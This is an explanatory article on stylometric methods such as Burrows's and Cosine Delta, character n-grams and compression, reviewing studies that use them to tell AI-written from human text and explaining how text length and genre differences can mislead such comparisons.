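Word lists usually run from 50 to 500 words, according to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts of the Apostles?* (2026), which applies Delta to the New Testament. In its tests, Delta rose as the list grew, so a Delta of 0.9 means little without the length of the list.

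Longer word lists have tended to be more accurate in tests on novels. Burrows found that accuracy fell as he cut his list from 150 words to 40, and Hoover tried lists of up to 800. Evert and colleagues tested lists of 10 to 10,000 words on novels in three languages. Burrows's Delta and Euclidean Delta did equally well up to about 500 words, then Euclidean Delta got worse. Beyond 5,000 words both got substantially worse, while Cosine Delta declined only slowly. Evert and colleagues concluded that the best number of words depends on the language, the kind of text, its length and how carefully it has been cleaned, and that nobody can know it beforehand.

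Rare words reduce accuracy mainly when they belong to a single book. A character's name can be common in one novel and absent from every other. Hoover removed every word that had more than 70 per cent of its occurrences in one text. Accuracy improved greatly, and only these trimmed lists attributed 19 of the 20 novels correctly. Removing personal pronouns also helped, but removing contractions made the results worse. Burrows's Delta already gives a low weight to words that occur in only a few texts, and Evert and colleagues think this is why it works better than Euclidean Delta on long word lists.

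They also tried having a trained classifier choose the words by repeatedly discarding those that helped least to tell the authors apart, which left between 234 and 381 words, depending on the language. Not all of these were function words. The English and French lists included a few Roman numerals, probably because some novelists wrote books with unusually many chapters, and the German list included old spellings such as "Heimath", which may reflect the editions more than the authors. On 155 German novels that the classifier had not seen, the 234 chosen words worked slightly better with Cosine Delta than the 2,000 most frequent words did, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.87 against 0.84 (1 means perfect grouping by author and 0 means chance). An investigator could choose words for AI attribution in this way, but that is partway to training a detector, and the chosen words might just as easily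 reflect how two websites format their text as how AI writes.

Advice based on novels may not transfer to AI attribution. These tests involved identifying which of 25 novelists wrote a book, and many moderately common words help with that. But Pawłowski and Walkowiak distinguished human from AI text most accurately with only about 100 words.

Questioned texts are also much shorter than novels. If the text in the invented example is 300 words long, a rate of 3.0 per 100 means that "and" occurs nine times. Chance would typically move that count by about three, or one per 100 words, which is more than the gap between the text and the AI profile. A word that occurs once in 1,000 words will usually have a count of zero, whoever wrote the text. A better formula can give such counts less weight, but it cannot add the information that a short text lacks.

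### Letter sequences and compression

Character n-grams are sequences of n consecutive characters, including spaces. The first three 3-grams of "The quick" are "The", "he " and "e q". Each word supplies several n-grams, so a short text contains more of them to count than words. They also capture word endings and the joins between words. An investigator can count them in place of words and apply any of the distances above.

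The choice of features can change which author a text appears closest to. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* compares the novel with books by Mary Shelley, her husband Percy and her father, William Godwin. On a map based on the 300 most frequent words, *Frankenstein* is clearly closest to Mary's other novels. On a map based on the 1,500 most frequent 3-grams, it is still far from Percy's work, but it is hard to tell whether Mary's novels or Godwin's are closer.

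Some methods use n-grams without counting how often each occurs. *Delta vs. N-Gram Tracing* (Proisl, Evert and colleagues) tests one of these, n-gram tracing, which forensic linguists designed for very short texts. It lists every distinct n-gram in the questioned text and finds what percentage of them appear anywhere in each candidate's known writing. With reference texts of 30,000 words and a questioned text of only 250, it identified the right novelist out of 25 about half the time, against 4 per cent for guessing, and beat Cosine Delta by a wide margin. Above about 3,000 to 5,000 words, Cosine Delta was generally better in German and at least as good in English, though not in French. Anyone adapting n-gram tracing to AI text would have to keep the AI and human sets the same size, because a larger set contains more n-grams and so overlaps more with any text.

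Compression programs can also measure similarity. A program such as gzip shrinks a file by replacing repeated strings with short references to their earlier occurrences. If an investigator joins the questioned text to the AI set and compresses the result, then does the same with the human set, the set that adds fewer extra bytes is the closer match. With C for the compressed size and |Q| for the length of the questioned text in bytes, the cost is

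(C(R + Q) − C(R)) / |Q|

Measuring stylistic distance with gzip compression needs no word list, but gzip can only refer back about 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words of English, so most of a large reference set would have no effect on the result.

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, use the same formula within single documents to measure how much the first half helps to compress the second. They also compress whole texts, including the human passages and model continuations that Reinhart and colleagues collected. Among texts of about 480 words, the AI ones compressed better on average, and the difference grew after roughly 20 sentences as the models' regularities built up. The gap was smaller between short posts on Reddit and those on Moltbook, a social media site where AI agents write the posts. Compressing a text by itself measures how repetitive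 it is but not whose writing it resembles, so a person's formulaic report could compress as well as a chatbot's essay.

### Which measure performs best

Pronin and Kazartsev compared the Delta measures on literature in four languages. For English, German and French, they used 75 novels per language, three by each of 25 authors, and a clustering program grouped the novels by distance alone. The Russian collection had 639 works by 89 authors from the eighteenth to the twenty-first century. They removed one Russian work at a time, attributed it to the author of its nearest neighbour, and averaged the accuracy so that prolific authors would not dominate. Cosine Delta and Rank-Turbulence Delta performed best in both tests, although the Russian works also tended to group by period. Both measures were most stable with lists of 500 to 2,000 words. Jensen–Shannon Delta matched or beat Burrows's Delta.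 Rank-Turbulence Delta did fairly well even on raw frequencies, which generally work badly for attribution.

Pronin and Kazartsev's method also shows how much each word adds to a distance. With a list of 3,000 words, the Burrows's Delta between Tolstoy and Dostoevsky was 0.429. Removing the 100 words that contributed most reduced it only to 0.367, so most of the difference was spread thinly over the other 2,900 words. The ranking of the words was also not very stable. When Pronin and Kazartsev repeatedly resampled the two men's 31 texts, typically only about 16 to 20 of the original 30 most important words remained in the top 30. A list of words said to identify AI writing deserves similar caution if it comes from a few dozen texts.

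Other comparisons have found different measures to be best. *Improving Burrows' Delta* tests a range of measures on novels in the same three languages and finds that Cosine Delta does best. The measures it outperformed include a variant that gives slightly more weight to frequent words and is meant for highly inflected languages, in which words take many endings. Kocher and Savoy (2018), in *Evaluation of text representation schemes and distance measures for authorship linking*, found that three less familiar distances, named after Tanimoto, Matusita and Clark, did better than the cosine on three collections of French and English literature. Their task was different, because they were looking for pairs of texts by the same writer with no labelled examples. Pronin and Kazartsev conclude from earlier work that no variant of Delta is best for every corpus and every kind of test.

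The choice of texts can matter more than the choice among good measures. Proisl and colleagues drew 5,000 random samples of 25 authors, with three books per author, from 973 German novels and cut every book to 30,000 words. Cosine Delta's accuracy ranged from 80 to 100 per cent across samples. It beat word n-gram tracing in about three quarters of the samples, but accuracy usually differed much less between the two methods than between samples. Even with the same 25 authors, changing the books could easily shift accuracy by 15 percentage points. A comparison of measures on a single corpus may therefore show little more than which measure suits that corpus.

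### From a distance to a verdict

Since a distance has no natural unit, it isn't obvious whether the gap between 0.53 and 0.63 in the invented example is large. The paper on Luke proposes turning distances into probabilities:

P(A) = e^(−c × Δ(Q, A)) / Σ e^(−c × Δ(Q, B))

The sum runs over every candidate B, including A, and c is a constant. In the example, the same two distances give AI a probability of 52 per cent with c at 1, 71 per cent with c at 10, and 99 per cent with c at 50. The probabilities add up to 100 per cent over the candidates, which assumes that one of them wrote the text. Such a figure would only be meaningful if someone had set c by checking the results against many texts of known origin.

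Milička and colleagues instead compare distances with ordinary human variation. For each scale of style, they take the average difference between human passages and the AI continuations written in their place. They then divide it by the standard error of the differences between two consecutive passages by the same person. A large result means the AI text differs from the human text by more than ordinary variation within a text would explain.

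### What a better formula cannot repair

A better measure can reduce the effect of particular weaknesses in the data. Dividing by the standard deviation stops "the" from dominating the distance. Capping z-scores or removing words that belong mostly to one text limits the effect of an outlying word. Normalisation adjusts for habits that are stronger in one text than another, and Rank-Turbulence Delta depends less on exact counts. These changes all deal with random variation or features of single texts.

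No distance formula can correct a confound such as comparing human diaries with AI essays. In the invented example, the human profile has "I" at 2.5 per 100 words and the AI profile has it at 0.8, and each formula gives the same distance whether authorship or genre caused the gap. Stein and Argamon reached a similar conclusion by studying the probability model implicit in Delta, which assumes that different authors' word frequencies vary in similar ways. They advise using Delta only on documents of one well-defined type.

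A better measure may even make a bad match look more convincing. Normalisation brings out any pattern that recurs across texts, and diary conventions recur as reliably as a writer's habits. Cosine Delta could therefore separate the two sets very cleanly by genre rather than by authorship.

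## How well does the method work when the texts are matched?

No formula can remove a difference in genre or topic, so a fair test needs human and AI texts written for the same task. Researchers have run such tests on essays, stories, diaries, speeches and encyclopedia entries, and the human and AI texts usually formed separate groups. Few measured how often the method mislabels a single text, which is the error rate that matters to someone trying to attribute one text.

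### Essays and stories written from the same prompts

Zhu and Lei (2025) applied Burrows's Delta to argumentative essays, and it was right more than 80 per cent of the time at lengths from about 100 to 550 words. That is a good result for such short texts. But at 80 per cent accuracy, one essay in five gets the wrong label, and the figure doesn't show how many of those errors are human essays labelled as AI.

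Common words in such essays probably contain more information than Delta extracts. *ArguGPT* (2023) describes 4,038 essays that seven GPT models wrote in response to class exercises and questions from the TOEFL and GRE tests, paired with a roughly equal number of low-, medium- and high-scoring human essays on the same questions. According to *Be Sure to Use the Same Writing Style*, a classifier trained only on the function words in these essays reached 94.33 per cent accuracy. Instructors who had not seen machine-written essays before were 61 per cent accurate. Unlike Delta, the classifier was trained on labelled examples, but that may not explain the whole gap, because Zhu and Lei's figure comes from a different experiment.

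For fiction, the most closely matched texts come from O'Sullivan's *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing* (2025). It compares 250 stories by people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, with 80 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 50 by Meta's Llama 3 70B. All the stories were written from the same two prompts, in which a person creates an artificial human and then either the creator or someone else falls in love with it. The human writers were asked for 150 to 500 words.

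O'Sullivan used the 100 most frequent words to calculate Burrows's Delta between every pair of stories. He plotted the results as a tree, which joins the most similar stories first, and as a map, which places similar stories close together. Stories by the same model clustered tightly, GPT-4's more tightly than GPT-3.5's, and the models' clusters formed a larger AI group. The human stories were much more spread out. A few GPT-3.5 stories fell in or near the human clusters.

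O'Sullivan reads the tight clusters as a sign that models have a narrower range of style than people. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because each AI cluster holds stories by one model while the human group holds stories by many writers. Ten stories by one person might also cluster tightly. A fair comparison would need several stories from each human writer.

He gives no error rate for single stories and describes the overlaps only as rare. He concludes that stylometry works at the level of whole collections and should not be used as evidence against students, whose writing changes with time, task, illness and help from tutors. *Voice Under Revision* similarly describes his study as an example of using Delta on short texts to capture aggregate differences.

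### Why a clean cluster is not an error rate

Two groups of texts can differ clearly on average while many of their members overlap. Suppose an investigator scores each text as its distance to the human profile minus its distance to the AI profile, so that a positive score points to AI. Suppose AI texts average +0.5 and human texts −0.5, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Labelling every text above zero as AI would then mislabel about 31 per cent of each group.

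If the investigator scores 20 texts from one source as a pool, the texts vary independently, and the pool's score is roughly their average, the standard deviation falls to 1/√20, or 0.22, of its value for single texts. Only about 1 per cent of pools then get the wrong label. A plot of the pools would show two clearly separated clusters, although the method would still mislabel nearly a third of single texts.

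A plot of single texts, like O'Sullivan's, avoids this problem but has others. Researchers colour the texts using labels they already have, and readers tend to group the texts by colour. Reducing 100 word frequencies to two dimensions distorts some of the distances between texts. A tree gives different groupings depending on the height at which the researcher cuts it, and a text near a boundary may move to a different group.

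An investigator can estimate separate error rates for human and AI stories by setting aside one story at a time, labelling it by its distance to the others, and counting the mistakes in each group. O'Sullivan's data and code are public, so anyone could do this. Even if none of the 250 human stories were labelled as AI, the true false-positive rate for stories of this kind could plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent.

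### Novels and speeches in large samples

Some of the clearest separations in this research come from pooled texts. The earliest is in *GPT-3 vs. Delta. Applying stylometry to large language models*, which tested whether GPT-3 could pass for ten English novelists. As a benchmark, the study compared 345 genuine 5,000-word extracts with two novels by each author, using Cosine Delta and the 150 most frequent words, and attributed 83.5 per cent of them correctly. The lowest rate for any author was 68.7 per cent.

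GPT-3 tended to write only about 330 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so each AI sample was made by joining many separate outputs until they passed 6,000 tokens. A single sample might therefore contain around 18 openings of novels. There were 320 combinations of model, prompt, temperature and imitated author. The AI samples formed their own cluster whichever novelist they imitated, and the strongest division within it was between versions of GPT-3. The most advanced version was taken for the novelist it was imitating 25 per cent of the time. These results concern models from 2022 imitating mostly Victorian prose, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

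In *How effective is OpenAI to write speeches for the US president?*, Savoy (2025) matched the texts more closely. He compared 38 State of the Union addresses by six presidents, from Reagan to Biden, with 740 imitations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Each prompt named the president and the year, listed possible topics, and included the real address from that year. He asked each model for ten versions of each speech because the models' speeches were only about a tenth as long as the real ones.

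Savoy then pooled the speeches into 18 profiles: the real addresses of each president, and each model's imitations of each president. He measured the distances between them with a formula that uses every word:

D(A, B) = Σ |f(A) − f(B)| / (2n)

Here n is the number of words in the shorter text, f(A) is the number of times a word occurs in that text, and f(B) is its count in the longer text, scaled down to the shorter text's length. The distance is 0 if the two texts use the same words equally often and 1 if they share no words.

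The 18 profiles formed separate clusters for the real addresses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The two models' profiles were closer to each other than to the presidents'. "We", "us" and "our" made up 8.3 per cent of GPT-4o's words and 4.2 per cent of the presidents'. Neither model used "she".

Unlike the most frequent words, the whole vocabulary reflects content and repetition. The GPT-3.5 imitations of Reagan contained 29,381 words but only 1,074 different ones, whereas Reagan's own addresses contained 32,490 words and 3,384 different ones. Ten versions of the same speech repeat many of the same words, so some of the distance between the clusters comes from asking for ten versions. GPT-4o's profiles also divided by party, with the three Republicans on one branch and the three Democrats on another, but the topics in the prompts alone could have produced this division.

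Savoy concludes that we can still identify a political speech written by a language model if it is longer than about 2,000 words. His comparison cannot establish this, because its profiles ranged from about 15,000 to 60,000 words and most of the generated speeches were far shorter than 2,000 words, averaging 494 for GPT-3.5 and 645 for GPT-4o.

### Russian diaries and the adjusted Rand index

Prompting a model to imitate someone is less demanding than training it on that person's writing. Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, did both, using a large archive of Russian diaries. They built eleven datasets of 500 texts each:

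- Three contained real diary entries. One was by the writer Mikhail Prishvin, one by twenty authors across three centuries, and one by more than a hundred people describing their work.
- Four contained imitations of Prishvin by GPT-3.5, GigaChat, Vicuna and Saiga. Each model saw two of his entries and wrote another.
- Four came from versions of the model Mistral 7B that the researchers had trained further on real diaries. For three of them they used LoRA, a technique that adjusts less than 1 per cent of a model's parameters. For the fourth they used DPO, which trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected.

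They cut each dataset to 6,000 tokens and grouped the datasets by distance, using the 1,000 most frequent single words, word pairs or trigrams. (A trigram here is a sequence of three words, not three letters.) They scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index, on which 1 means perfect agreement with the true categories and 0 means chance. The index considers every pair of items and counts the pairs that belong together in both the categories and the clusters. It then corrects for the number that chance would produce:

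ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that are together in both the true categories and the clusters. A is the number of pairs together in the true categories, and B is the number together in the clusters. M is the average of A and B, and E is A × B divided by the number of all possible pairs.

The diary experiment has four categories: human, prompted, LoRA and DPO. Cosine Delta with trigrams made one mistake, placing the LoRA imitation of Prishvin among the prompted texts. If each category is counted as a few pooled samples, the categories contain 3, 4, 3 and 1 items and the clusters contain 3, 5, 2 and 1. This gives an adjusted Rand index of 0.698, exactly the score that Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya report, which suggests that their score rests on the placement of eleven pooled samples rather than thousands of diary entries.

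| Method | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Cosine Delta, trigrams | 0.70 |
| Burrows's Delta, single words | 0.53 |
| Trained classifier (RuModernBERT) | 0.28 |
| Cosine Delta, single words | 0.12 |

With so few samples, a few changes in the clustering can shift the index a lot. For example, the score for Burrows's Delta is exactly what would result if the prompted texts formed one cluster, the DPO text stood alone, and the LoRA and human texts shared two clusters, one with two of each and the other with one of each. That arrangement fits the researchers' remark that Burrows's Delta could not tell the LoRA diaries from the real ones. Cosine Delta with single words did worst, although it usually beats Burrows's Delta on novels. This may be because it depends on the collection's average, which leaned towards AI since eight of the eleven samples were AI.

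The index also penalises mistakes that an investigator might not care about. Cosine Delta with trigrams separated the human samples from all the AI ones, and its only mistake was to confuse two kinds of AI text. The classifier, trained on just 1,000 texts, often confused Vicuna and GigaChat with the LoRA models. That lowered its score, but it labelled no human diary as AI. Its lower index (0.28 against 0.70) therefore doesn't show that it was worse at telling people from machines. Separating three human samples correctly is also weak evidence of a low false-positive rate, because a method that mislabelled half of all human samples would still get all three right one time in eight.

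Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya think trigrams work because they capture short connecting phrases in Russian, such as "о том, что" (roughly "about the fact that"), which the models did not reproduce consistently. But the researchers note that the LoRA models wrote some nonsense. Trigrams are probably good at catching broken sentences, which would not help identify a model that writes fluent Russian.

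They repeated the test on texts from a Russian detection competition that included thirteen models. They again pooled the texts, with one sample per model and one for all the human writers. The human sample was separate from the thirteen model samples, and models from the same family grouped together. Because there was only one human sample, this test cannot give a false-positive rate either.

### Why short texts give noisy profiles

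Researchers pool texts because a short text gives a poor estimate of its writer's habits. If a writer uses a word at a rate p, and chance alone decides where it appears, then the rate measured in a text of n words will typically be off by

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a word that makes up 3 per cent of a writer's words, as "and" might, the formula gives these errors:

| Length of text | Expected uses | Typical error, per 100 words |
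|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 500 words | 15 | 0.8 |
| 2,000 words | 60 | 0.4 |
| 5,000 words | 150 | 0.2 |

Halving the error takes four times as much text. At 2,000 words, the error is less than half the difference in the frequency of "and" between the invented AI and human profiles in the previous section.

Counting many words averages out some of this error, but Burrows's Delta ignores the sign of each difference, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. This biases the measure, making a short text look far from every profile, including its own author's. The bias could explain some of the spread among O'Sullivan's human stories if their lengths varied more than those of the models' stories.

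The usual guidance on length comes from Maciej Eder's *Does size matter?* (2015). Eder drew samples of increasing length from books by known authors and checked how often Delta identified the right author. The results became stable at about 2,500 words for Latin prose and about 5,000 for novels in English, German, Polish and Hungarian. The minimum was much the same with other classifiers, and with sequences of letters or grammatical categories instead of words. A summary by the Computational Stylistics Group, to which Eder belongs, reports that Delta identified the wrong author more than 60 per cent of the time with 1,000-word samples from 63 English novels.

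He also found that a sample of words picked at random from a book worked much better than a continuous passage of the same length. A passage may be mostly dialogue or mostly description, and either can raise the rate of certain words for pages at a time. The formula above treats words as scattered at random, so it underestimates the error in a real passage.

Eder later revised his minimum in *Short samples in authorship attribution* (2017), which tested each of 100 English novels by 33 authors against the rest. For many of them, including Henry James's *The Ambassadors*, fewer than 2,000 words were enough. Others needed far more, and for *Bleak House* the answer depended on how many frequent words he counted. The method failed to match a few books, such as Stevenson's *Catriona*, to their author at any length. He points out that we can discover that a book is difficult only when we already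 know who wrote it, so we cannot tell whether an anonymous text is difficult.

Other stylometrists have worked with less text. In *Question on sample size*, Evans (2018) asked a mailing list about advice that samples need at least 3,000 words. Hoover replied that he had got good results with 500 words or even fewer, though results generally weaken as samples shrink. He added that his tests of the disputed *Federalist* essays almost always attributed No. 55 to Hamilton. Mosteller and Wallace had attributed it to Madison, but it was their weakest case for him.

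These minimums do not transfer directly to AI text. Eder's method had to choose among dozens of novelists, and a random guess among 33 of them would be right only about 3 per cent of the time. With only two options, human or AI, the chance of guessing correctly is much higher. The amount of text needed also depends on how different the writers are. Eder observes that Hemingway and Dickens will always be easier to tell apart than the Brontë sisters. If language models differ from people more than novelists differ from each other, a few hundred words may be enough, and Zhu and Lei's results suggest that they often are. Detecting a model that writes more like a person would require longer texts, and the investigator cannot know in advance how long.

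### Ten sentences from an encyclopedia

The highest accuracy on short single texts comes from Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*. They took the openings of 2,424 Wikipedia articles, mostly from a copy made in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They asked six models to describe the same subjects in ten sentences, once in plain terms and once in the style of Wikipedia. The human texts averaged 243 tokens, and the models' averages ranged from 144 to 249.

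They used a trained classifier, LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, rather than a distance measure. It used up to 3,000 features, including the frequencies of words, short phrases and sequences of grammatical categories such as noun and verb. To stop the classifier from recognising subjects, they never put the same subject in both the training and the test texts. It told Wikipedia texts from GPT-4 texts with 98 per cent accuracy on equal numbers of each, and did at least as well with the other models.

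The researchers also had the classifier choose among all seven sources at once, and it wrongly attributed about 2 per cent of the human-written Wikipedia texts to a model. With a smaller set of 196 ready-made features, such as the variety of the vocabulary and the number of comparative adjectives, that figure rose to about 10 per cent. So even in a well-matched test on one kind of text, the false-positive rate can vary considerably with the features the investigator chooses.

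It is also unclear whether the classifier learned to recognise human writing in general. Przystalski and colleagues acknowledge that different people wrote the Wikipedia articles, and several may have edited each one. The models wrote each of their texts alone and in one go, and no prompt asked for a mixture of styles. GPT-4's grammar varied less from text to text than Wikipedia's did, which the researchers say is perhaps to be expected when the human texts have many authors. An encyclopedia written by one careful person might look more like GPT-4 on this measure.

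Other clues came from the task. The Wikipedia texts contained more names and dates than the models' texts, but a person describing a subject from memory might also leave out the dates. GPT-4 overused "significant", "notable" and "despite".

For a different competition, Przystalski and colleagues trained their classifiers on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents and tested them on reviews and news. Their best score was 0.54, where random guessing gets about 0.5. A simple baseline scored 0.66 and the best entry 0.81. The Wikipedia results still stand, but this test shows that they apply only to texts of that kind.

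### The age of the models

The newest model in the four matched comparisons of diaries, stories, speeches and encyclopedia entries is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and only Savoy included it. All four studies used GPT-3.5, and the other models, such as GPT-4, Llama 2 and 3, Vicuna and Falcon, are of similar age. O'Sullivan called for tests on GPT-5, and Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya said that their method was unproven even against GPT-4o. Newer models use common words differently from older ones, so these figures may not hold for text written today.

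Przystalski and colleagues trained a classifier on human texts and texts by five of the six models, then tested it on texts by the sixth. It recognised more than 99 per cent of the texts by GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Orca and Falcon, but 94 per cent of those by Llama 3 and 88 per cent of those by GPT-4. Llama 3 and GPT-4 were also the models whose texts it most often confused with Wikipedia when it was trained on all six.

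The other studies do not all suggest that better models are harder to detect. O'Sullivan found that GPT-4's stories were more uniform than GPT-3.5's, and that GPT-3.5's stories, not GPT-4's, sometimes landed among the human ones. In Savoy's study of speeches, GPT-4o was closer than GPT-3.5 to the presidents in word and sentence length but further from them in its use of "we". A newer model can move towards human writing on some features and away from it on others, so whether it becomes harder to detect depends partly on which features the investigator counts.

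## How does a difference in genre mislead the comparison?

In the matched tests, people and models had the same task, so their texts belonged to the same genre. Without such matching, the AI set may be essays and the human set stories, diaries or news. Genre strongly affects how often the most common words appear. Stories follow people through events, so they use more "I", "he" and "was". Reports describe things and how they relate, often in phrases such as "the cost of the repair of the bridge", so they use more "the" and "of".

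The word counts in UCREL's *Frequency lists* give an idea of how large such differences are. UCREL, a language research centre at Lancaster University, took the counts from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts. "You" occurs about 12.9 times per 1,000 words in imaginative writing and 2.7 times in informative writing. For "would", the rates are about 4.5 and 2.3, and its short form "'d" is nearly nine times as common in imaginative writing.

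### A human report that looks like AI writing

Suppose a person has written a report, and the investigator has only AI essays and human stories to compare it with. The table gives invented frequencies per 100 words. The standard deviations are 2.0 for "I", 1.0 for "the" and 0.8 for "of".

| Text or profile | I | the | of | Delta to the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned report | 0.2 | 7.0 | 4.0 | |
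| AI essays | 0.3 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| Human stories | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.38 |
| Human reports | 0.25 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 0.08 |
| Human reports and stories, pooled | 2.13 | 5.7 | 2.85 | 1.23 |

For the AI essays, the three gaps divided by their standard deviations are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.35. For the human stories, they are 1.9, 2.5 and 2.75, which average 2.38. Because the report is almost seven times as far from the stories as from the essays, the investigator concludes that an AI wrote it. But the difference reflects only that reports resemble essays more than they resemble stories.

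Almost any human report would also be attributed to AI, and an AI-written story would probably pass as human. The investigator might not notice the problem, because the method would seem to tell AI from human writing perfectly when tested on the reference texts. Each essay would be closest to the other essays, and each story to the other stories.

If the investigator adds a set of human reports and keeps the standard deviations fixed, the human reports are nearest, at a distance of 0.08, and the verdict is correct. But if the investigator pools the reports with the stories, the combined profile resembles neither genre, its distance is 1.23, and the verdict is wrong again.

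Adding reports only to the human set creates the opposite bias, so the AI set needs reports too. Suppose an AI-written report has "I" at 0.1, "the" at 6.8 and "of" at 4.1. Its Delta is 0.34 to the AI essays and 0.14 to the human reports, so the investigator would wrongly attribute it to a person.

### How much the common words reveal about genre

The frequencies of common words can be enough to identify a text's genre. In *Topic Modeling Genre* (2021), a trained classifier identified the subgenre of French classical and Enlightenment plays with 90.5 per cent accuracy from the z-scores of the 3,500 most frequent words, the same kind of scores that Delta uses. But a list that long contains many words tied to subject matter, so the result doesn't show how much the function words contributed.

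*Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks* (2014) is a purer test, because its method uses only function words and records how they follow one another. When the researchers compared each play in a group of 20 histories and comedies with the rest, every play was closest on average to the others of its own genre. Shakespeare's comedies resembled Chapman's writing more than Marlowe's, and the reverse was true of his histories. Wang mentions a related mistake, in which function-word patterns that seemed to depend on a writer's gender turned out to reflect genre conventions.

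The same 2014 paper found that two texts by one author in different genres were generally more alike than two texts by different authors in the same genre, which were in turn more alike than two texts that differed in both. This is reassuring for ordinary authorship attribution, since a candidate's novels can still help identify that candidate's letters.

It is much less reassuring for AI attribution, because the human set seldom contains other writing by the questioned text's author. The rest of the ranking implies that the text will tend to be closer to whichever set shares its genre, unless habits common to people but not to models outweigh the genre difference.

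### Students' essays and encyclopedia entries

Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, compared human and model writing in two genres. They took 50 argumentative essays by college students and the opening paragraphs of 50 Wikipedia entries, then had ChatGPT-3.5 write essays and entries on the same topics. One set of prompts specified no length, and the other specified 1,000 words.

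They first counted 27 function words and used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the texts varied. Along the strongest direction, human texts tended to use "not", "that", "be" and "this" more often, and ChatGPT used "and" more often. This direction clearly separated human texts from ChatGPT texts, but it also clearly separated the two human genres from each other.

The test statistics that Dentella and colleagues report imply that, in the comparison that used the longer prompts, a randomly chosen human text scores higher than a randomly chosen ChatGPT text 92 per cent of the time. A randomly chosen student essay scores higher than a randomly chosen human Wikipedia entry 98 per cent of the time. So the direction that best distinguished people from ChatGPT distinguished the two human genres at least as well. ChatGPT's texts, whether essays or entries, were closer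 to the human Wikipedia entries than to the students' essays. An investigator whose human set contained only student essays would therefore probably have mistaken a human Wikipedia entry for ChatGPT's work.

ChatGPT varied less between genres than people did, but how much it varied depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for 1,000 words, its essays scored higher than its encyclopedia entries on this direction in 52 per cent of pairs, close to chance. When the prompts left the length open, its essays scored higher in 93 per cent of pairs.

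To explain these patterns, Dentella and colleagues turned to **multidimensional register analysis**, which the linguist Douglas Biber introduced in 1988. It works as follows:

1. A program labels each word with its grammatical category and calculates how often each feature occurs, such as past-tense verbs or nominalisations (nouns formed from other words, such as "development").
2. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, finds groups of features that tend to rise and fall together across texts. Each group forms a dimension.
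3. Each feature has a loading on each dimension. Features with loadings of the same sign tend to occur together, and features with opposite signs tend to replace one another.
4. The researcher interprets the dimension from its features. If past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns occur together, for example, the dimension probably measures storytelling.
5. Every text gets a score on each dimension, which is high if it uses the positive features often and the negative ones rarely.

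Biber reduced 67 features to six dimensions. Dentella and colleagues kept 20 common features and found three dimensions, which accounted for about half of the variation among the texts.

| Dimension | Positive features | Negative features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information density | Verbs of thought, infinitives, present tense | Nouns, adjectives before nouns | Student essays stood apart from human Wikipedia entries and all ChatGPT texts |
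| Adverbs and passives against nominalisations | Adverbs, passives | Nominalisations, phrases joined by "and" | Human texts stood apart from ChatGPT texts in both genres |
| Narration | Present tense | Past tense, third-person pronouns | Human texts varied more than ChatGPT texts, which avoided narration |

Only the contrast between adverbs and nominalisations looks like a mark of ChatGPT that doesn't depend much on genre. Information density reflects both genre and ChatGPT's habits, because ChatGPT's essays resemble human encyclopedia entries in this respect. Delta averages the differences in all the words into one number, so an investigator who sees only that number cannot tell whether a text resembles the AI set because of ChatGPT's own habits or because it is dense with information.

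The study covers one model, from November 2023, and two genres, so the particular features may not hold for newer models. Dentella and colleagues also draw on earlier work by Jack Grieve, one of the co-authors, who argues that authors differ in style because they write in subtly different registers. If he is right, no procedure can fully separate authorship from register, and the best investigators can do is compare texts in the same register.

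Milička and colleagues applied Biber's original dimensions to a wider range of models, up to GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which had continued human texts from many genres. Most of the models shifted the texts towards the informational end of the first dimension, so AI text differs from human text partly in the same way that a report differs from a conversation. When they compared GPT-3.5's chat version with the version that simply continues a text, the differences on the first two dimensions came mostly from fiction, including humour, mystery and romance, while press and academic texts differed little. An AI profile based on fiction may therefore be a poor guide to AI reports, even from the same model.

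Models follow genre to some extent. The AI fiction in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) was most similar to human fiction of the same genre. The study measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, which reflect content as well as style. *Register alignment of ChatGPT-generated academic texts* compares 100 ChatGPT texts with 100 human ones, all journal articles or textbooks in biology or history, and reports mixed results on how well ChatGPT matches the two genres.

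### One writer, several clusters

Even within one genre, a change of format can split a single writer's texts into separate groups. Iakovlev and Littvay tested this on 1,109 Congressional Research Service reports on American law, each credited to one of 282 analysts. They counted three-letter sequences, plotted the reports on a map and measured how closely each analyst's reports clustered. Their measure, the silhouette, runs from −1 to 1 and is high when texts lie much closer to their own group than to the next nearest group.

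The silhouette score for the most prolific analysts was 0.47 among short reports alone. When Iakovlev and Littvay pooled all the formats, it was still 0.41, but several analysts had more than one cluster. Keith Bea's 67 reports, for example, formed a dense group and a smaller separate one. Iakovlev and Littvay think the most likely reason is that short and long reports use different templates and standard passages. The service also revised its templates over the decades, and analysts changed specialisms. The clusters still contained few reports by other analysts, so pooling the formats split one person's work but rarely mixed it with someone else's.

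Subject matter had less effect. Iakovlev and Littvay took 942 reports by 36 analysts who had each written on at least two topics, and calculated the average similarity between pairs of reports:

| Pair of reports | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same author, different topics | 0.83 |
| Same author, same topic | 0.82 |
| Different authors, same topic | 0.72 |
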